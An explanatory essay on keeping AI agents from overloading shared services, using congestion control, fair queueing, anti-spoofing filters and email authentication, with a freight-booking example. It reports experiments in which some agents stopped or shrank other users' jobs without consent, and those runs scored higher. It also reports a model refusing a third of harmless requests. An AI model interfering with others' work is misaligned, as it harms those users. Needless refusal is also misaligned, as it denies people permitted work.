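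Backoff for agents also needs randomness. Suppose a brief fault makes 500 freight requests fail together. If every client waits exactly one second, all 500 return together, the service handles 100, and the other 400 fail again. Doubling the wait gives the service more time between bursts, but the remaining requests still arrive together. The usual remedy is for each client to wait a random time between zero and a limit, and to double the limit after each failure. With a limit of eight seconds, the 500 requests arrive at about 63 a second. A Retry-After header can cause the same bunching if every client receives the same value, so the service should vary it or clients should add a random delay.

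Jacobson also designed a version of his rule for request traffic, such as DNS queries, where the sender controls the time between requests. The sender slows down by doubling the interval and speeds up by raising the rate by a fixed amount. Shortening the interval by a fixed amount instead would raise the rate more sharply as the interval shrinks. Cutting 100 milliseconds from a one-second interval raises the rate from 1 to 1.11 requests a second, but cutting 100 milliseconds from a 200-millisecond interval raises it from 5 to 10. Earlier schemes that shortened the interval by a fixed amount oscillated badly, while Jacobson's version performed well in simulation.

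A retry budget limits the number of retries rather than their timing. If an agent's retries are limited to 10% of its new requests, an agent that sends five new requests a second can retry once every two seconds. During a complete outage, 20 such agents would send 110 requests a second, compared with up to 400 if they could retry each request three times.

Retry budgets matter more when agents call one another in a chain. Say the furniture maker's agent calls the haulier's agent, which calls a subcontractor's, which looks up a lorry in a database. If each of the three tries four times before giving up, one order can produce 64 lookups. The simplest fix is to let only the agent nearest the fault retry. Alternatively, each agent can pass on a deadline and the number of attempts left.

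Tasks can also multiply when nothing has failed. If an agent splits its work into five subtasks, and each of those splits into five more, down to four levels, the total is 780 subtasks. Every IP packet carries a counter that each router reduces by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero, which stops packets from circling forever. A similar counter on tasks would limit the number of levels but not the number of subtasks, since a limit of four levels would still allow all 780. It would be better to give the original task a budget, such as 100 requests, and have each agent divide what remains among the subtasks it creates.

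### What should count as load

Jacobson could count packets because packets of similar size use about the same amount of a link's capacity. The work needed to answer an agent's request varies far more. Looking up a lorry might take the freight service a few milliseconds, while planning a month of deliveries across Europe might take hours of computation. A limit of five requests a second counts each of these as one request.

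The service could count something closer to the resources actually used, such as processor time, money or tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) includes a test of this kind, in which agents run overnight jobs for different researchers on a shared token budget. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million output tokens, but the budget is 100 million and the agents together may use at most 400,000 a minute. At that rate they would exhaust the budget in 250 minutes, but a job takes 900 minutes at its planned size. A cap on the rate is therefore not enough when the total is also limited.

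Often nobody knows how much work a task will take until it ends. The service can reserve an estimated amount of the agent's allowance, deduct the actual amount afterwards and stop any task that passes an agreed ceiling. It can also apply the conservation principle by limiting how many unfinished tasks each agent may have. An agent with a limit of four starts a fifth only when one of the four ends, so hard tasks slow it down without anyone having to predict how much work they will take. But while a TCP sender gets feedback within seconds at most, an agent may wait hours to learn that its tasks are too heavy, so the service should report the length of its queue when it accepts a task.

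Very small requests cause a different problem. Nagle found that TCP often sent a single typed character in a 41-byte packet, of which 40 bytes were addressing and other overhead. He proposed holding new characters while earlier data was still unacknowledged, then sending them together. Users on a fast network noticed no delay, and on a slow one 24 characters could share a packet. An agent checking the stock of 30 kinds of chair could likewise combine the checks that pile up while it waits for the first reply.

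### Whether agents hold back on their own

A model can understand that a service is busy and choose to wait, but experiments so far do not support relying on that instead of these mechanisms.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports 43 runs, each lasting 30 to 100 rounds, in which three or four agents decided each round whether to request a unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. The agents could not communicate, but they knew the capacity, the number of agents and how many had requested a unit in recent rounds. With four agents and two units, larger models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8%. Four agents deciding by coin flip would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds on average.

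These models are old, and Mori and Johnson warn that other differences between the runs may explain the effect of size. The scoring also encouraged requests. An agent gained a point if it requested when there was room or stayed out when an overload occurred, and lost a point otherwise, so an agent that prevented an overload by staying out lost a point. If all four agents had requested with the probability that gives both choices the same expected score, about 65%, they would have overloaded the resource in 57% of rounds. Much of the overload may therefore come from self-interest rather than poor reasoning. This is little reassurance for the freight service, because its users have similar incentives. Prompts also made a large difference. In groups of three sharing one unit, agents told they were cautious caused overload in 25% of rounds, and agents told they were optimistic did so in 89%.

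*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested newer models and found errors in both directions. Sixteen agents each had one job to complete on either of two simulated servers. Server A failed and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as down. In a controlled version of this situation, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried server A in 1,152 decisions unless their instructions explained that it might recover. TCP avoids this mistake by always testing for a little more capacity.

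The opposite error appeared once the agents had proof of the recovery. Nine agents had one round left, server A could complete six jobs and server B two, so a good split would have finished eight. Four of the five models sent all or nearly all of their valid requests to A and finished about six. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and finished 4.88 on average. If each agent had chosen independently at random, with the best probability for each server, the average would have been 7.40. Each agent had picked a working server, but identical information led them to the same one. Telling Luna and Haiku how many agents were competing did not solve this. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), an earlier route-choice experiment by the same team, found that a shared warning about other drivers pushed the agents' choices in the same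 direction and congestion persisted.

Letting agents communicate helps, but they still do much worse than a single agent that serves every user. Paliskara and colleagues compared such an agent with teams in which each user had a separate agent, using up to five models and 77 scenarios in four settings. On the shared token budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 7% for teams that could not and 64% for the single agent. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5, in the same order, were 12%, 2% and 32%.

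As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models instead stopped or shrank others' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so it is hard to discourage by judging agents on results alone. A Claude model judged whether there was consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.

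### What helped groups of agents share

Ezaki and colleagues improved some models' results by putting a different random number in each agent's prompt, with no instruction on how to use it. GPT-6.1 Sol's average rose from 6.00 completed jobs to 7.25, and Gemini's rose from 5.04 to 7.25. When all nine agents in a group received the same number, Sol's average fell to 5.12. The numbers had little effect on Luna and none on Haiku, and in another test Claude Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests that contained one. An explicit rule was more reliable for some models. When told that agents with numbers below 0.22 should use server B and the rest server A, Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and averaged 7.46. Randomised backoff works on the same principle, and a client library can apply it without relying on the model.

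Clear priorities also helped. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' settings, four agents had to get software changes through a shared testing queue before a deadline. Teams normally secured about 80% of the achievable value. With a lead agent, a stated order of priority and an instruction to drop the last change, they secured 97%, which was more than a single agent serving everybody achieved. But somebody must have the authority to set the order of priority, and independent firms may not have such a person.

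A check built into the tool can work without a leader. When agents shared a food order or a booking, one often checked out before reading the others' messages. The researchers reran team runs that had failed in this setting. Opus 5 agents honoured the overlooked request in 45.5% of plain reruns, 47.4% of reruns where only a lead could check out, and 73.1% of reruns where the MCP server blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages.

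The freight service could apply both lessons by giving each refused agent a different time to retry and not processing its request before then. It would also need a way to deal with firms whose software ignores the refusal and keeps sending requests.

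## Limiting senders that do not slow down

Congestion control runs on hosts, so any operator can switch it off or install a more aggressive version. Engineers warned from the 1980s onwards that self-interested operators would overload the internet again. It has not collapsed as it did in 1986, and researchers disagree about why. Self-interested operators could also overload the freight service.

### Why each host gains by sending more

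*On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* (Nagle, 1985) described the problem ten months before the first collapse. Gateways normally sent packets in the order they arrived, so a host could get more capacity by sending more, even though total throughput fell as other hosts did the same.

Nagle imagined a gateway with unlimited memory. It never has to drop a packet for lack of room, but every packet has a limited lifetime, 15 seconds by default. Each gateway subtracts the time the packet spends there, always at least one second. If packets keep arriving faster than the gateway can send them, the queue grows until each packet waits for almost its whole lifetime. The packets that get out have one second left. The next gateway subtracts that second and discards them, so nothing reaches its destination.

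Nagle compared this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by adding animals to shared land and together they overgraze it. An agreement to behave well can work in a small group but tends to fail as the group grows. An authority can order good behaviour if violations are easy to see, as Brazil did when it banned devices that rapidly redialled failed telephone calls. But it is hard to define a well-behaved host by what an outsider can observe. Nagle preferred to change the rules so that well-behaved hosts got better service. He called this a market solution, although it involved no money.

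### How much a selfish host could gain

Most web data travels from servers to people's computers. Server operators have limited reason to send too fast, but the people downloading want speed. Savage, Cardwell and colleagues (1999) showed in *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver* that the people downloading can control the speed even though the server sends the data, because the server sets its rate by the acknowledgements their computers return.

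Slow start enlarges the window with every acknowledgement, so a receiver that acknowledges each packet in three pieces makes the window quadruple every round trip instead of doubling. After three round trips, the window reaches 64 packets rather than 8. A receiver can also acknowledge data that has not arrived yet, at the risk of losing some of it. Savage and colleagues report in slides on this work that their modified client needed fewer than 75 lines of Linux code and fetched most web pages in two round trips. According to *Misbehaving TCP Receivers Can Cause Internet-Wide Congestion Collapse*, an attacker who sends early acknowledgements to many servers at once can multiply their effective bandwidth by up to 30 million.

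The remedy was to put a random number in every packet and make the receiver return the running sum of those numbers. A receiver that has missed a packet can't calculate the sum, so a false report can only slow its download. But a selfish user has no reason to install software that removes an advantage, and the slides suggest that servers might have to restrict service for anyone who hasn't installed it.

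The freight service could have the same flaw as TCP. If each agent is limited to four unfinished tasks but reports for itself when a task has ended, it can free a slot at any time, whether or not the task has ended. The service should free a slot only on evidence from its own records or from the haulier.

*Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (Akella, Seshan and colleagues, 2002) examined whether the whole network could survive widespread cheating. It modelled a game in which every connection adjusts its congestion control to get the most throughput, and looked for Nash equilibria, states in which no sender can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. With the older Reno version of TCP and routers that dropped packets only when full, the network still ran reasonably efficiently at equilibrium. With a newer version, SACK, it ran very inefficiently, even if routers began dropping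 packets before they were full.

This is probably because Reno often stalls after losing several packets at once, which slows down an aggressive sender. SACK lets the receiver list exactly what has arrived, so the sender recovers quickly. This helped honest senders, but it also meant that aggressive senders were slowed down less. Something similar could happen if the freight service made refusals faster and retries easier without limiting either.

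Garg (2002), in *A game-theoretic approach towards congestion control in communication networks*, concluded that all voluntary schemes inevitably collapse if users are selfish. SACK has since become standard in common operating systems, but no such collapse has followed. One reason is surely that most people use the TCP that came with their computer and never choose a strategy. Agents may be less passive, because an operator can tell an agent in one sentence to get the bookings by any means, and the agent can then write its own client.

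### Enforcement inside the network

By 1999 some engineers thought the internet could no longer rely on every developer to write software that slowed down during congestion. In *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, Floyd and Fall argued that the network itself had to help control the use of its resources. Routers could isolate connections from one another or support the senders that still slowed down.

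Nagle had already proposed a form of isolation in which the gateway keeps a separate queue for each source host and takes one packet from each in turn, skipping empty queues. A host that floods the gateway lengthens only its own queue. A host's best strategy is to keep exactly one packet waiting, which also benefits the other hosts. If the gateway runs out of memory, it drops the last packet in the longest queue.

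This method counts packets, so a host that sends 1,500-byte packets gets three times as much data through as one that sends 500-byte packets. Demers, Keshav and Shenker corrected this in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm* (1989). Their router calculates when each packet would finish if the link took one bit from each queue in turn, then sends the one that would finish first, so it sends about three small packets for each large one. The freight service could do the same with estimated processing time in place of bits, so that a request to plan a month of deliveries counts for more of a firm's share than a request to look up a lorry.

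Active queue management needs less record-keeping. A router using Random Early Detection, the best-known version, starts to drop or mark packets before its queue is full, and does so more often as the average queue grows. This gives cooperative senders an early signal to slow down but does little to limit senders that ignore it. If the router drops 10% of all packets, a host that keeps sending 60 a second still gets 54 through. Akella and colleagues found that a simple mechanism based on CHOKe could restore efficiency without a queue for every sender. CHOKe compares each arriving packet with one chosen at random from the queue and discards both if they belong to the same connection, so a connection with 44% of the queue loses packets far more often than one with 3%.

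Traffic policing sets a maximum rate for each customer and drops anything above it, while traffic shaping queues the excess. Both can use a token bucket, in which a customer receives tokens at a fixed rate, uses them to send traffic, and can save up a limited number. If the freight service gave each firm five tokens a second, each good for one request, and let it save 20, a firm that had been quiet could send 20 requests at once and then five a second. Such bursts can delay other users, so the bucket size matters as well as the rate.

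### One large customer among twenty

Suppose 19 of the freight service's firms each want to send four requests a second and the twentieth wants to send 60. The total is 136 requests a second, but the service can handle only 100.

| How the service divides its capacity | Each modest firm gets | The large firm gets |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to requests sent | 2.94 | 44.1 |
| Max-min fairness between firms | 4 | 24 |
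| Max-min fairness, after the large firm splits into 20 identities | 2.56 | 51.3 |

Serving requests in order of arrival gives roughly the first result, because everyone gets 100/136 of what they ask for. Fair queueing aims at max-min fairness, under which anyone who wants less than an equal share gets all they ask for and the others divide what remains. An equal share here is five, but the 19 modest firms take only four each, or 76 in total, which leaves 24 for the large firm.

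In the last row, the large firm has opened 20 accounts that each try to send three requests a second. There are now 39 identities, so an equal share is 100/39, or 2.56 requests a second. Every identity tries to send more than that, so each gets 2.56. The modest firms are worse off than they would be with no enforcement.

The large firm would gain nothing from a few extra accounts. With six accounts it still gets 24 requests served, because an equal share among 25 accounts is exactly four. It starts to gain with a seventh, and with 29 it gets all 60 of its requests served.

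Nagle saw that his own scheme had this weakness, because a sender could use many source addresses to impersonate many hosts. He called this a network security problem and did not discuss it further. Opening several connections at once has a similar effect where routers or senders divide capacity by connection. In tests by Philip, Seshan and colleagues, reported in *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services*, the file-sharing service Mega often left competing services with less than 10% of their fair share, partly because it used several connections to transfer one file.

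### Whether senders or operators now prevent overload

*How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention* (Brown, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) suggests that competition between congestion control algorithms no longer determines how much bandwidth most connections get. Two connections compete this way only if their packets wait in the same queue at a shared bottleneck. Internet providers limit customers to the speed they paid for and isolate them from one another. Many also expand their links to other networks to keep them no more than 60% to 70% full. Most connections are too short for congestion control to affect them, and video, which accounts for most of the data, needs only a limited rate.

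The measurements supporting this view are weak. Brown and colleagues took about 9,900 speed tests from June 2023 and discarded 5,761 that had too few data points. Of the other 4,133, they classed 4,008 as limited by the application or the receiver and 90 as probably mobile, which left 35 that might have competed for bandwidth. But they excluded any test that the application or receiver had limited at any point, so some of these may have competed for bandwidth at other times. They also cite a study that found policing on only 7% of paths, although shaping is harder to detect. They present their view as a hypothesis and propose a more direct measurement.

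Researchers also disagree about what network operators do. *The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control in Networks with Fairness-Enforcing Routers*, by McCullough, Raghavan and Snoeren, describes growing use of fair queueing and similar methods. But Philip and colleagues write that most providers do little to police congestion between users and forward packets in order of arrival. They say sharing still depends on senders, and that large companies behave well partly to avoid bad publicity and partly so that their competitors will too.

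Google's BBR congestion control algorithm could take too much of a link, though it was not designed to. Google published BBR in 2016 and made it the default for YouTube. *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, 2019) found that the first version took about 40% of a link whether it competed with one conventional connection or 16. When there were 16, each got less than 4% of the link, while an equal share would have been about 6%.

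Conventional algorithms slow down when packets are lost, but the first version of BBR did not. It limited its unacknowledged data to twice the product of its estimated bandwidth and the round-trip time it expected on an empty path. Suppose conventional connections fill a fraction *p* of a long queue of *q* packets, on a link that sends *c* packets a second. BBR gets the remaining bandwidth, (1 − *p*)*c*. About every ten seconds it nearly stops sending to measure the empty path, but the other connections' packets are still in the queue, so it measures a delay of *pq*/*c*. Its limit is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q* packets. BBR takes bandwidth from the other connections until its own share of the queue, (1 − *p*)*q*, reaches that limit, which happens when *p* is one half. The pauses lower its average share of the bandwidth from 50% to about 40%. The calculation does not include the number of competing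 connections, so BBR could not adjust its share when there were more of them.

An early Google presentation showed one BBR connection competing with one conventional connection. In that test, a 40% share for BBR looks generous, because an equal share would be half. By March 2019, *BBR v2* (Cardwell, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) listed low throughput for competing connections among the first version's faults, and Google has since released two revisions. Anyone who writes a client library for agents should test it against many other clients at once, because a client that shares well with one other may not share well with 50.

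*Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* (Duke and Fairhurst, March 2025), the IETF's guidance, calls for comprehensive testing to prevent harm to existing traffic, but it cannot stop a company from deploying a private algorithm on its own servers. Philip and colleagues suggest that companies publish a minimum standard and promise to fix any violation by a deadline. For example, a company could promise never to leave competing traffic with less than 25% of its fair share, and to fix violations within 180days. This relies on reputation, so it works better for a well-known company such as Google than for an anonymous client.

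Brown's and Philip's teams may both be largely right, since Brown's asks what usually determines bandwidth and Philip's asks what happens when two services do share an unmanaged queue. The internet probably avoided another collapse because default software backs off, many providers cap what each customer can send, and operators keep adding capacity. Nobody has measured how much each contributes. Added capacity matters because isolation only divides existing capacity. Netflix and Comcast settled a 2014 dispute over an overloaded link between their networks with a commercial agreement and a bigger link.

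### Quotas, queues, prices and deposits for agents

The freight service can limit senders more easily than an internet provider can, because every request passes through it. Nagle thought separate queues worked best at such a choke point. The service can choose among several kinds of limit.

| Limit | What the service must know | Effect in the example | Who does worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of five requests a second for each firm | Which firm sent each request | Serves 81 requests and leaves room for 19 unused | Firms with occasional bursts |
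| Separate queue for each firm | Which firm sent each request | Gives modest firms 4 and the large firm 24 | Brokers that book for many clients |
| Price for each request | That somebody has paid | Depends on what each request is worth to the sender | Firms with little money |
| Deposit for each reservation | Who paid, and whether they cancelled | Discourages idle reservations but not lookups | Firms short of cash |

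Queues waste less capacity than quotas, but both depend on what the service counts as one firm. Suppose the large customer is a broker booking for 15 small shippers that each want four requests a second. A queue for each firm gives the broker 24 requests a second, or 1.6 for each shipper. If the service counted shippers instead, all 34 businesses would get 2.94, but the broker could then gain capacity by inventing more shippers.

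Prices avoid this problem, because 60 requests cost the same whether they come from one account or 20. If senders prepay, the service doesn't need to know who they are. But a rich firm's idle query can displace a poor firm's urgent one. A price also restrains an agent only if whoever pays can change the agent's behaviour, so the client software should enforce a spending limit that the model cannot raise.

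Deposits suit behaviour that the service can judge only afterwards, such as reserving lorries and then cancelling. With a deposit of €20 a lorry, a firm that reserves 50 and cancels 45 loses €900. Somebody has to decide which cancellations were justified, and honest firms have money tied up in the meantime.

The service could also charge a fee for each account to discourage splitting. In the example, the large firm gains 27.3 requests a second from 19 extra accounts, or about 1.4 per account. A fee greater than the value of that capacity would remove the incentive, but it would also burden a small firm that needs only one account. A refundable deposit would have to be much larger, because the firm expects to get it back.

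Bandara and colleagues combine several of these ideas in their alternative to blocking agents from websites. They propose tiers of access based on what an agent is doing and for whom, on the principle that the agent owes whatever the person it represents would owe. A free tier would have a rate limit, and subscribers would pay by the token instead of by the page. The researchers reject charging for every query.

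Tiers would turn away fewer legitimate users than blocking does. The freight service might allow one price check a second in a free tier and offer paid tiers to firms that book in volume. But a free allowance for each identity rewards firms for splitting their requests across identities even more than a queue does, since a firm with 60 free accounts would get its 60 requests a second without paying. Tiers based on intent also give a commercial data collector a reason to call itself a private shopper.

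None of these limits protects the service from a large enough flood of requests, because refusing a request takes work too. If refusing a request takes 2% of the work of making a booking, 1,000 unwanted requests a second use up a fifth of the service's capacity. The service should therefore start with the checks that take the least work and apply its limits before passing a request to a model.

### When several services share one resource

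Nagle conceded that making each switch fair would not make the whole network fair. Similarly, three booking services might each divide their own capacity fairly but together overload a database of lorries that they all consult. If the database can answer 100 requests a second and each service sends 100, it receives 300. A firm with an account at all three services also gets three allowances.

Reid and colleagues argue that as agents cross organisational boundaries, controlling them depends less on what any one organisation can do and more on shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action. This general argument fits the booking case well. The database could give each booking service a third of its capacity without any wider agreement. That would prevent the overload, but a firm with three accounts would keep its advantage.

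To limit each firm across all three, the services would have to agree on a common count, a way to recognise the same firm everywhere, and someone to hear complaints about wrongful refusals. They might hesitate, because a common count could show each service how much business its customers give to its rivals. The limit would also fail if a firm could use a different name at each service, so the services would first need to tie every identity to an accountable owner.

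## Establishing who sent a message

Quotas, queues and bans all depend on knowing which firm sent each request. Email, like IP, originally had no way to check who sent a message, so for years anyone could send email under another person's name. Engineers later devised checks for both, but many networks still don't check the source addresses of packets that leave them, and nobody can make them do so. Email authentication spread further, partly because a few large mailbox providers began rejecting senders that didn't use it.

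### Forged source addresses

An attacker who forges a source address does not receive the reply, but in a reflected flood the attacker wants the reply to go to somebody else. To knock the freight service offline, an attacker could send small queries to thousands of DNS servers, each with the freight service's address as its source. The servers would send their answers to the freight service. If a 60-byte query produces a 3,000-byte answer, 20 megabits a second of queries produce a gigabit a second of answers. Lone, Frik and colleagues (2022), in *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators*, call forged addresses a primary means of mounting large floods. The largest flood on record when they wrote hit Amazon Web Services in February 2020 and peaked at about 2.3 terabits a second.

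Forgery also puts the blame on the wrong party. Ferguson and Senie warned in *Network Ingress Filtering* (2000) that a victim who blocks the apparent source may cut off an innocent network. In April 2019 an attacker exploited this by forging the addresses of large US banks while scanning the internet. Security products then blocked the banks' addresses, so people using those products could not reach their banks, according to Luckie, Beverly and colleagues in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*.

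Ferguson and Senie's document, usually called BCP 38, recommends a simple filter. An internet provider knows which addresses each customer may use, so its router can drop any packet from that customer with a different source. In their example, the customer has the block 204.69.207.0/24, which covers the 256 addresses that begin with 204.69.207:

```
IF    the source address is in 204.69.207.0/24
THEN  forward the packet
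ELSE  drop it
```

Checking source addresses works best close to the sender. A router in the middle of the internet carries traffic from many networks, so it often cannot determine which sources belong on which link. Ferguson and Senie considered having routers check that the route back to the source uses the link the packet arrived on, but decided against it because traffic often takes different paths in each direction.

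The filter does not stop an attacker from forging a neighbour's address in the same block, or from flooding a victim from a genuine address. But the victim then knows which network the attack came from and can complain to it or block it. The filter also interfered with Mobile IP, in which travelling devices sent packets from their home addresses, so Mobile IP's designers had to add a way to send those packets back through the home network first.

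### Why many networks still do not filter

A network that filters forged packets out of its outgoing traffic pays to set up the filter and keep it accurate, but still receives as many forged packets as before. The benefit goes to other networks. *SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) identifies this mismatch as the obstacle to adoption.

CAIDA, an internet measurement centre at UC San Diego, runs a project called Spoofer that tests which networks filter out packets with forged source addresses. Volunteers install a program that sends such packets to CAIDA's servers, and any that arrive have escaped filtering. Luckie and colleagues found that at least a quarter of the networks tested in the year to August 2019 let forged packets out, and that filtering had not measurably increased in a decade.

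The latest year of results in CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing* is similar. Of 777 networks tested over IPv4, the older and more common version of IP, 202 (26%) let at least some forged packets out. Over the newer IPv6, 244 of 842 (29%) did. The IPv4 count excludes tests from behind routers that rewrite source addresses, as most home routers do.

Volunteers choose which networks to test, so these figures are not estimates for the whole internet. The true share may be higher. *Martians Among Us* (2025) looked at networks that passed on packets with source addresses that should never appear on the public internet, and found that Spoofer listed 62.67% of them as blocking forgeries. The Spoofer results could still be right, because a network can filter its own customers' packets and still pass on bad packets from its neighbours.

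Telling operators about the problem has not helped much. In the 2022 study, Lone, Frik and their colleagues found 2,320 operators whose networks let forged packets out, and randomly assigned them to receive one of eight kinds of notice or none. Some notices went privately to the operator, others through a national security team or a public mailing list, and some mentioned what other operators were doing. No kind of notice produced significantly more fixes than sending nothing. Operators who answered a survey blamed a lack of time and technical expertise.

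Individual networks can keep letting out forged packets for years. CAIDA first received forged packets from a North American network called ACS-INTERNET in September 2016 and was still receiving them nine years later, according to its *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025). CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) lists the network as fixed.

The victim of a reflected flood cannot put pressure on the network that let the forged packets out, because nothing in the packets the victim receives identifies that network. An email recipient, by contrast, can check the claimed sender and refuse the message.

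### Three checks on one forged email

Suppose a thief wants the furniture maker in Dijon to pay its haulier's next invoice into the thief's bank account. The thief owns the domain bulkpost.example and sends this message:

```
Sending server:   203.0.113.9
MAIL FROM:        bounce@bulkpost.example
DKIM-Signature:   d=bulkpost.example
From:             accounts@haulier.example
Subject:          Our new bank details
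```

Mail servers return undeliverable messages to the MAIL FROM address. The clerk in Dijon normally sees only the From line, where the thief can write anything.

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets the owner of a domain publish a list in DNS of the servers that may send its mail. The furniture maker's mail server looks up the list for bulkpost.example, finds 203.0.113.9 on it and records a pass. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a cryptographic signature. The domain after "d=" also belongs to the thief, so the signature is valid when the mail server checks it against that domain's public key. The message has passed two checks, neither of which involved the haulier.

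The third check, DMARC, closes this gap by comparing the domain in the From line with the domains that passed SPF or DKIM. The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), calls a match "alignment". A message needs one aligned pass, from either check. A subdomain such as mail.haulier.example would normally match haulier.example, but bulkpost.example does not, so the message fails. In a DMARC record, the haulier can ask receivers to reject messages that fail (`p=reject`), treat them as suspicious (`p=quarantine`) or do nothing in particular (`p=none`).

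| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief's message above | Pass, for bulkpost.example | Pass, for bulkpost.example | Fail |
| Genuine invoice, sent directly | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Genuine invoice, forwarded unchanged from another mailbox | Usually fail | Pass | Pass |
| Genuine message through a mailing list that adds a footer | Pass, for the list's domain | Fail | Fail |
| Thief's message from haulier-billing.example | Pass | Pass | Pass |

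In the last row, the thief has registered a similar domain name and set up all three checks correctly. DMARC protects only the exact domain. It also doesn't check the display name, so a thief can put "Lyon Haulage Accounts" in front of an unrelated address.

### How forwarding and mailing lists broke the checks

A forwarded message reaches its final mail server from the forwarder's machine, which is not on the original sender's SPF list. The DKIM signature usually stays valid if the forwarder doesn't change the message. Herr and Levine therefore require domains that publish `p=reject` to sign their mail with DKIM rather than rely on SPF alone.

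Mailing lists cause more trouble because they often add a footer or put the list's name in the subject line, and either change can invalidate the signature. If the author's domain publishes `p=reject`, subscribers' mail servers may then reject the message. The list software may treat the rejections as a sign of dead addresses and unsubscribe people whose addresses still work.

The standard forbids receivers to reject mail solely because of a `p=reject` policy, but it acknowledges that few receivers make allowances for indirect mail and that its advice is unlikely to change this. Mailing lists work around the problem by rewriting the From line. A message from bob@example.com might arrive from bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. The rewritten message passes DMARC, but the field that DMARC was meant to protect no longer contains the author's own address.

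Engineers have spent a decade looking for a better method. The best-known proposal, Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), has each intermediary sign a record of its checks before passing the message on. Neither ARC nor any alternative has been widely adopted.

### Mailbox providers as gatekeepers

A domain owner can publish an SPF list without waiting for anyone else. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) scanned 12 million domains and found that 56.5% had one. But a receiver that rejected all unauthenticated mail would also lose much legitimate mail. Large mailbox providers could be the first to require authentication because businesses need to reach their users.

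After Google began requiring some form of authentication for every message to Gmail, the number of unauthenticated messages that Gmail users received fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. In the same announcement, Google introduced stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024. These rules cover anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Yahoo and AOL accounts were part of the same change, according to the City of Montreal's *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024*, a notice to the city's senders.

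Google phased in its rules for bulk senders, requiring a DMARC record and one-click unsubscribe for marketing email from June 2024 at the earliest. A record with `p=none` was enough, so a sender could comply without asking receivers to reject forgeries. Gmail stepped up enforcement in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

Microsoft followed in May 2025 with rules for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* says that mail that breaks these rules goes to the junk folder first and may later bounce. Domains above that threshold must pass both SPF and DKIM, according to Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*, whereas DMARC itself needs only one aligned pass.

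In October 2024 Google reported that Gmail users were getting 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion over the year so far, and that 50% more bulk senders were following its recommended practices. These are Google's figures for its own policy, with no comparison group. But the drop was large and came soon after the new rules, so the rules probably caused much of it.

### What authentication says about conduct

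Spammers can authenticate their messages too, by buying a domain, publishing an SPF list and signing every message. A drop in unauthenticated messages therefore does not necessarily mean less spam. Herr and Levine stress that a DMARC pass implies no judgement of the message or of the domain's owner.

Authentication does let a provider build a reputation for each domain. If anyone could send mail as haulier.example, complaints about that mail would be poor evidence of the haulier's conduct. Once the provider can identify the forgeries, it can hold the haulier responsible for the rest. Google does this in its rules for bulk senders, withholding help with delivery problems when users report more than 0.3% of a sender's mail as spam.

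A spammer can escape a bad reputation by abandoning the name and buying another, so a newcomer with no history might be honest or might be a spammer using a new domain. The freight service would have the same difficulty with new accounts. It could give each one a small allowance at first and raise it as the firm completes bookings, though this would also slow down honest newcomers.

### Signed requests and signed cards

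An agent's name in a web request is as easy to forge as the From line of an email. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group, which Flanagan describes, is working on a remedy. The general idea is that the operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key. The agent's software signs parts of each request, and the website checks the signature. A rival would then have to steal the furniture maker's key to book lorries in its name.

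The signature proves only that someone with the furniture maker's key signed the request. The freight service does not learn which employee wanted the booking or whether that person had permission to make it. A dishonest website could also forward a signed request to another site, so the signature should cover the name of the intended site and expire quickly.

Signed requests identify the party asking for work, while a signed A2A Agent Card helps identify the party offering it. A valid signature shows that the card has not changed since it was signed, but an attacker can copy the haulier's card, change the address and sign the result with another key. The new signature is also valid, like the thief's DKIM signature for bulkpost.example. The furniture maker's agent must therefore check that the key belongs to the haulier, a check similar to the one DMARC added to email. It should also refuse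 an unsigned card in the name of a haulier that normally signs its cards, because an attacker can delete the signature.

### Tokens and workload identity

MCP's access tokens come from OAuth, a framework that lets a person give a program limited access without handing over a password. A token can name the person, the program and the permission. When the furniture maker's agent checks the stock, its token might contain:

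```
{ "iss": "https://login.furniture.example",
  "sub": "employee-417",
  "act": { "sub": "dispatch-agent" },
  "aud": "https://stock.furniture.example",
  "scope": "stock:read",
  "exp": 1796464800 }
```

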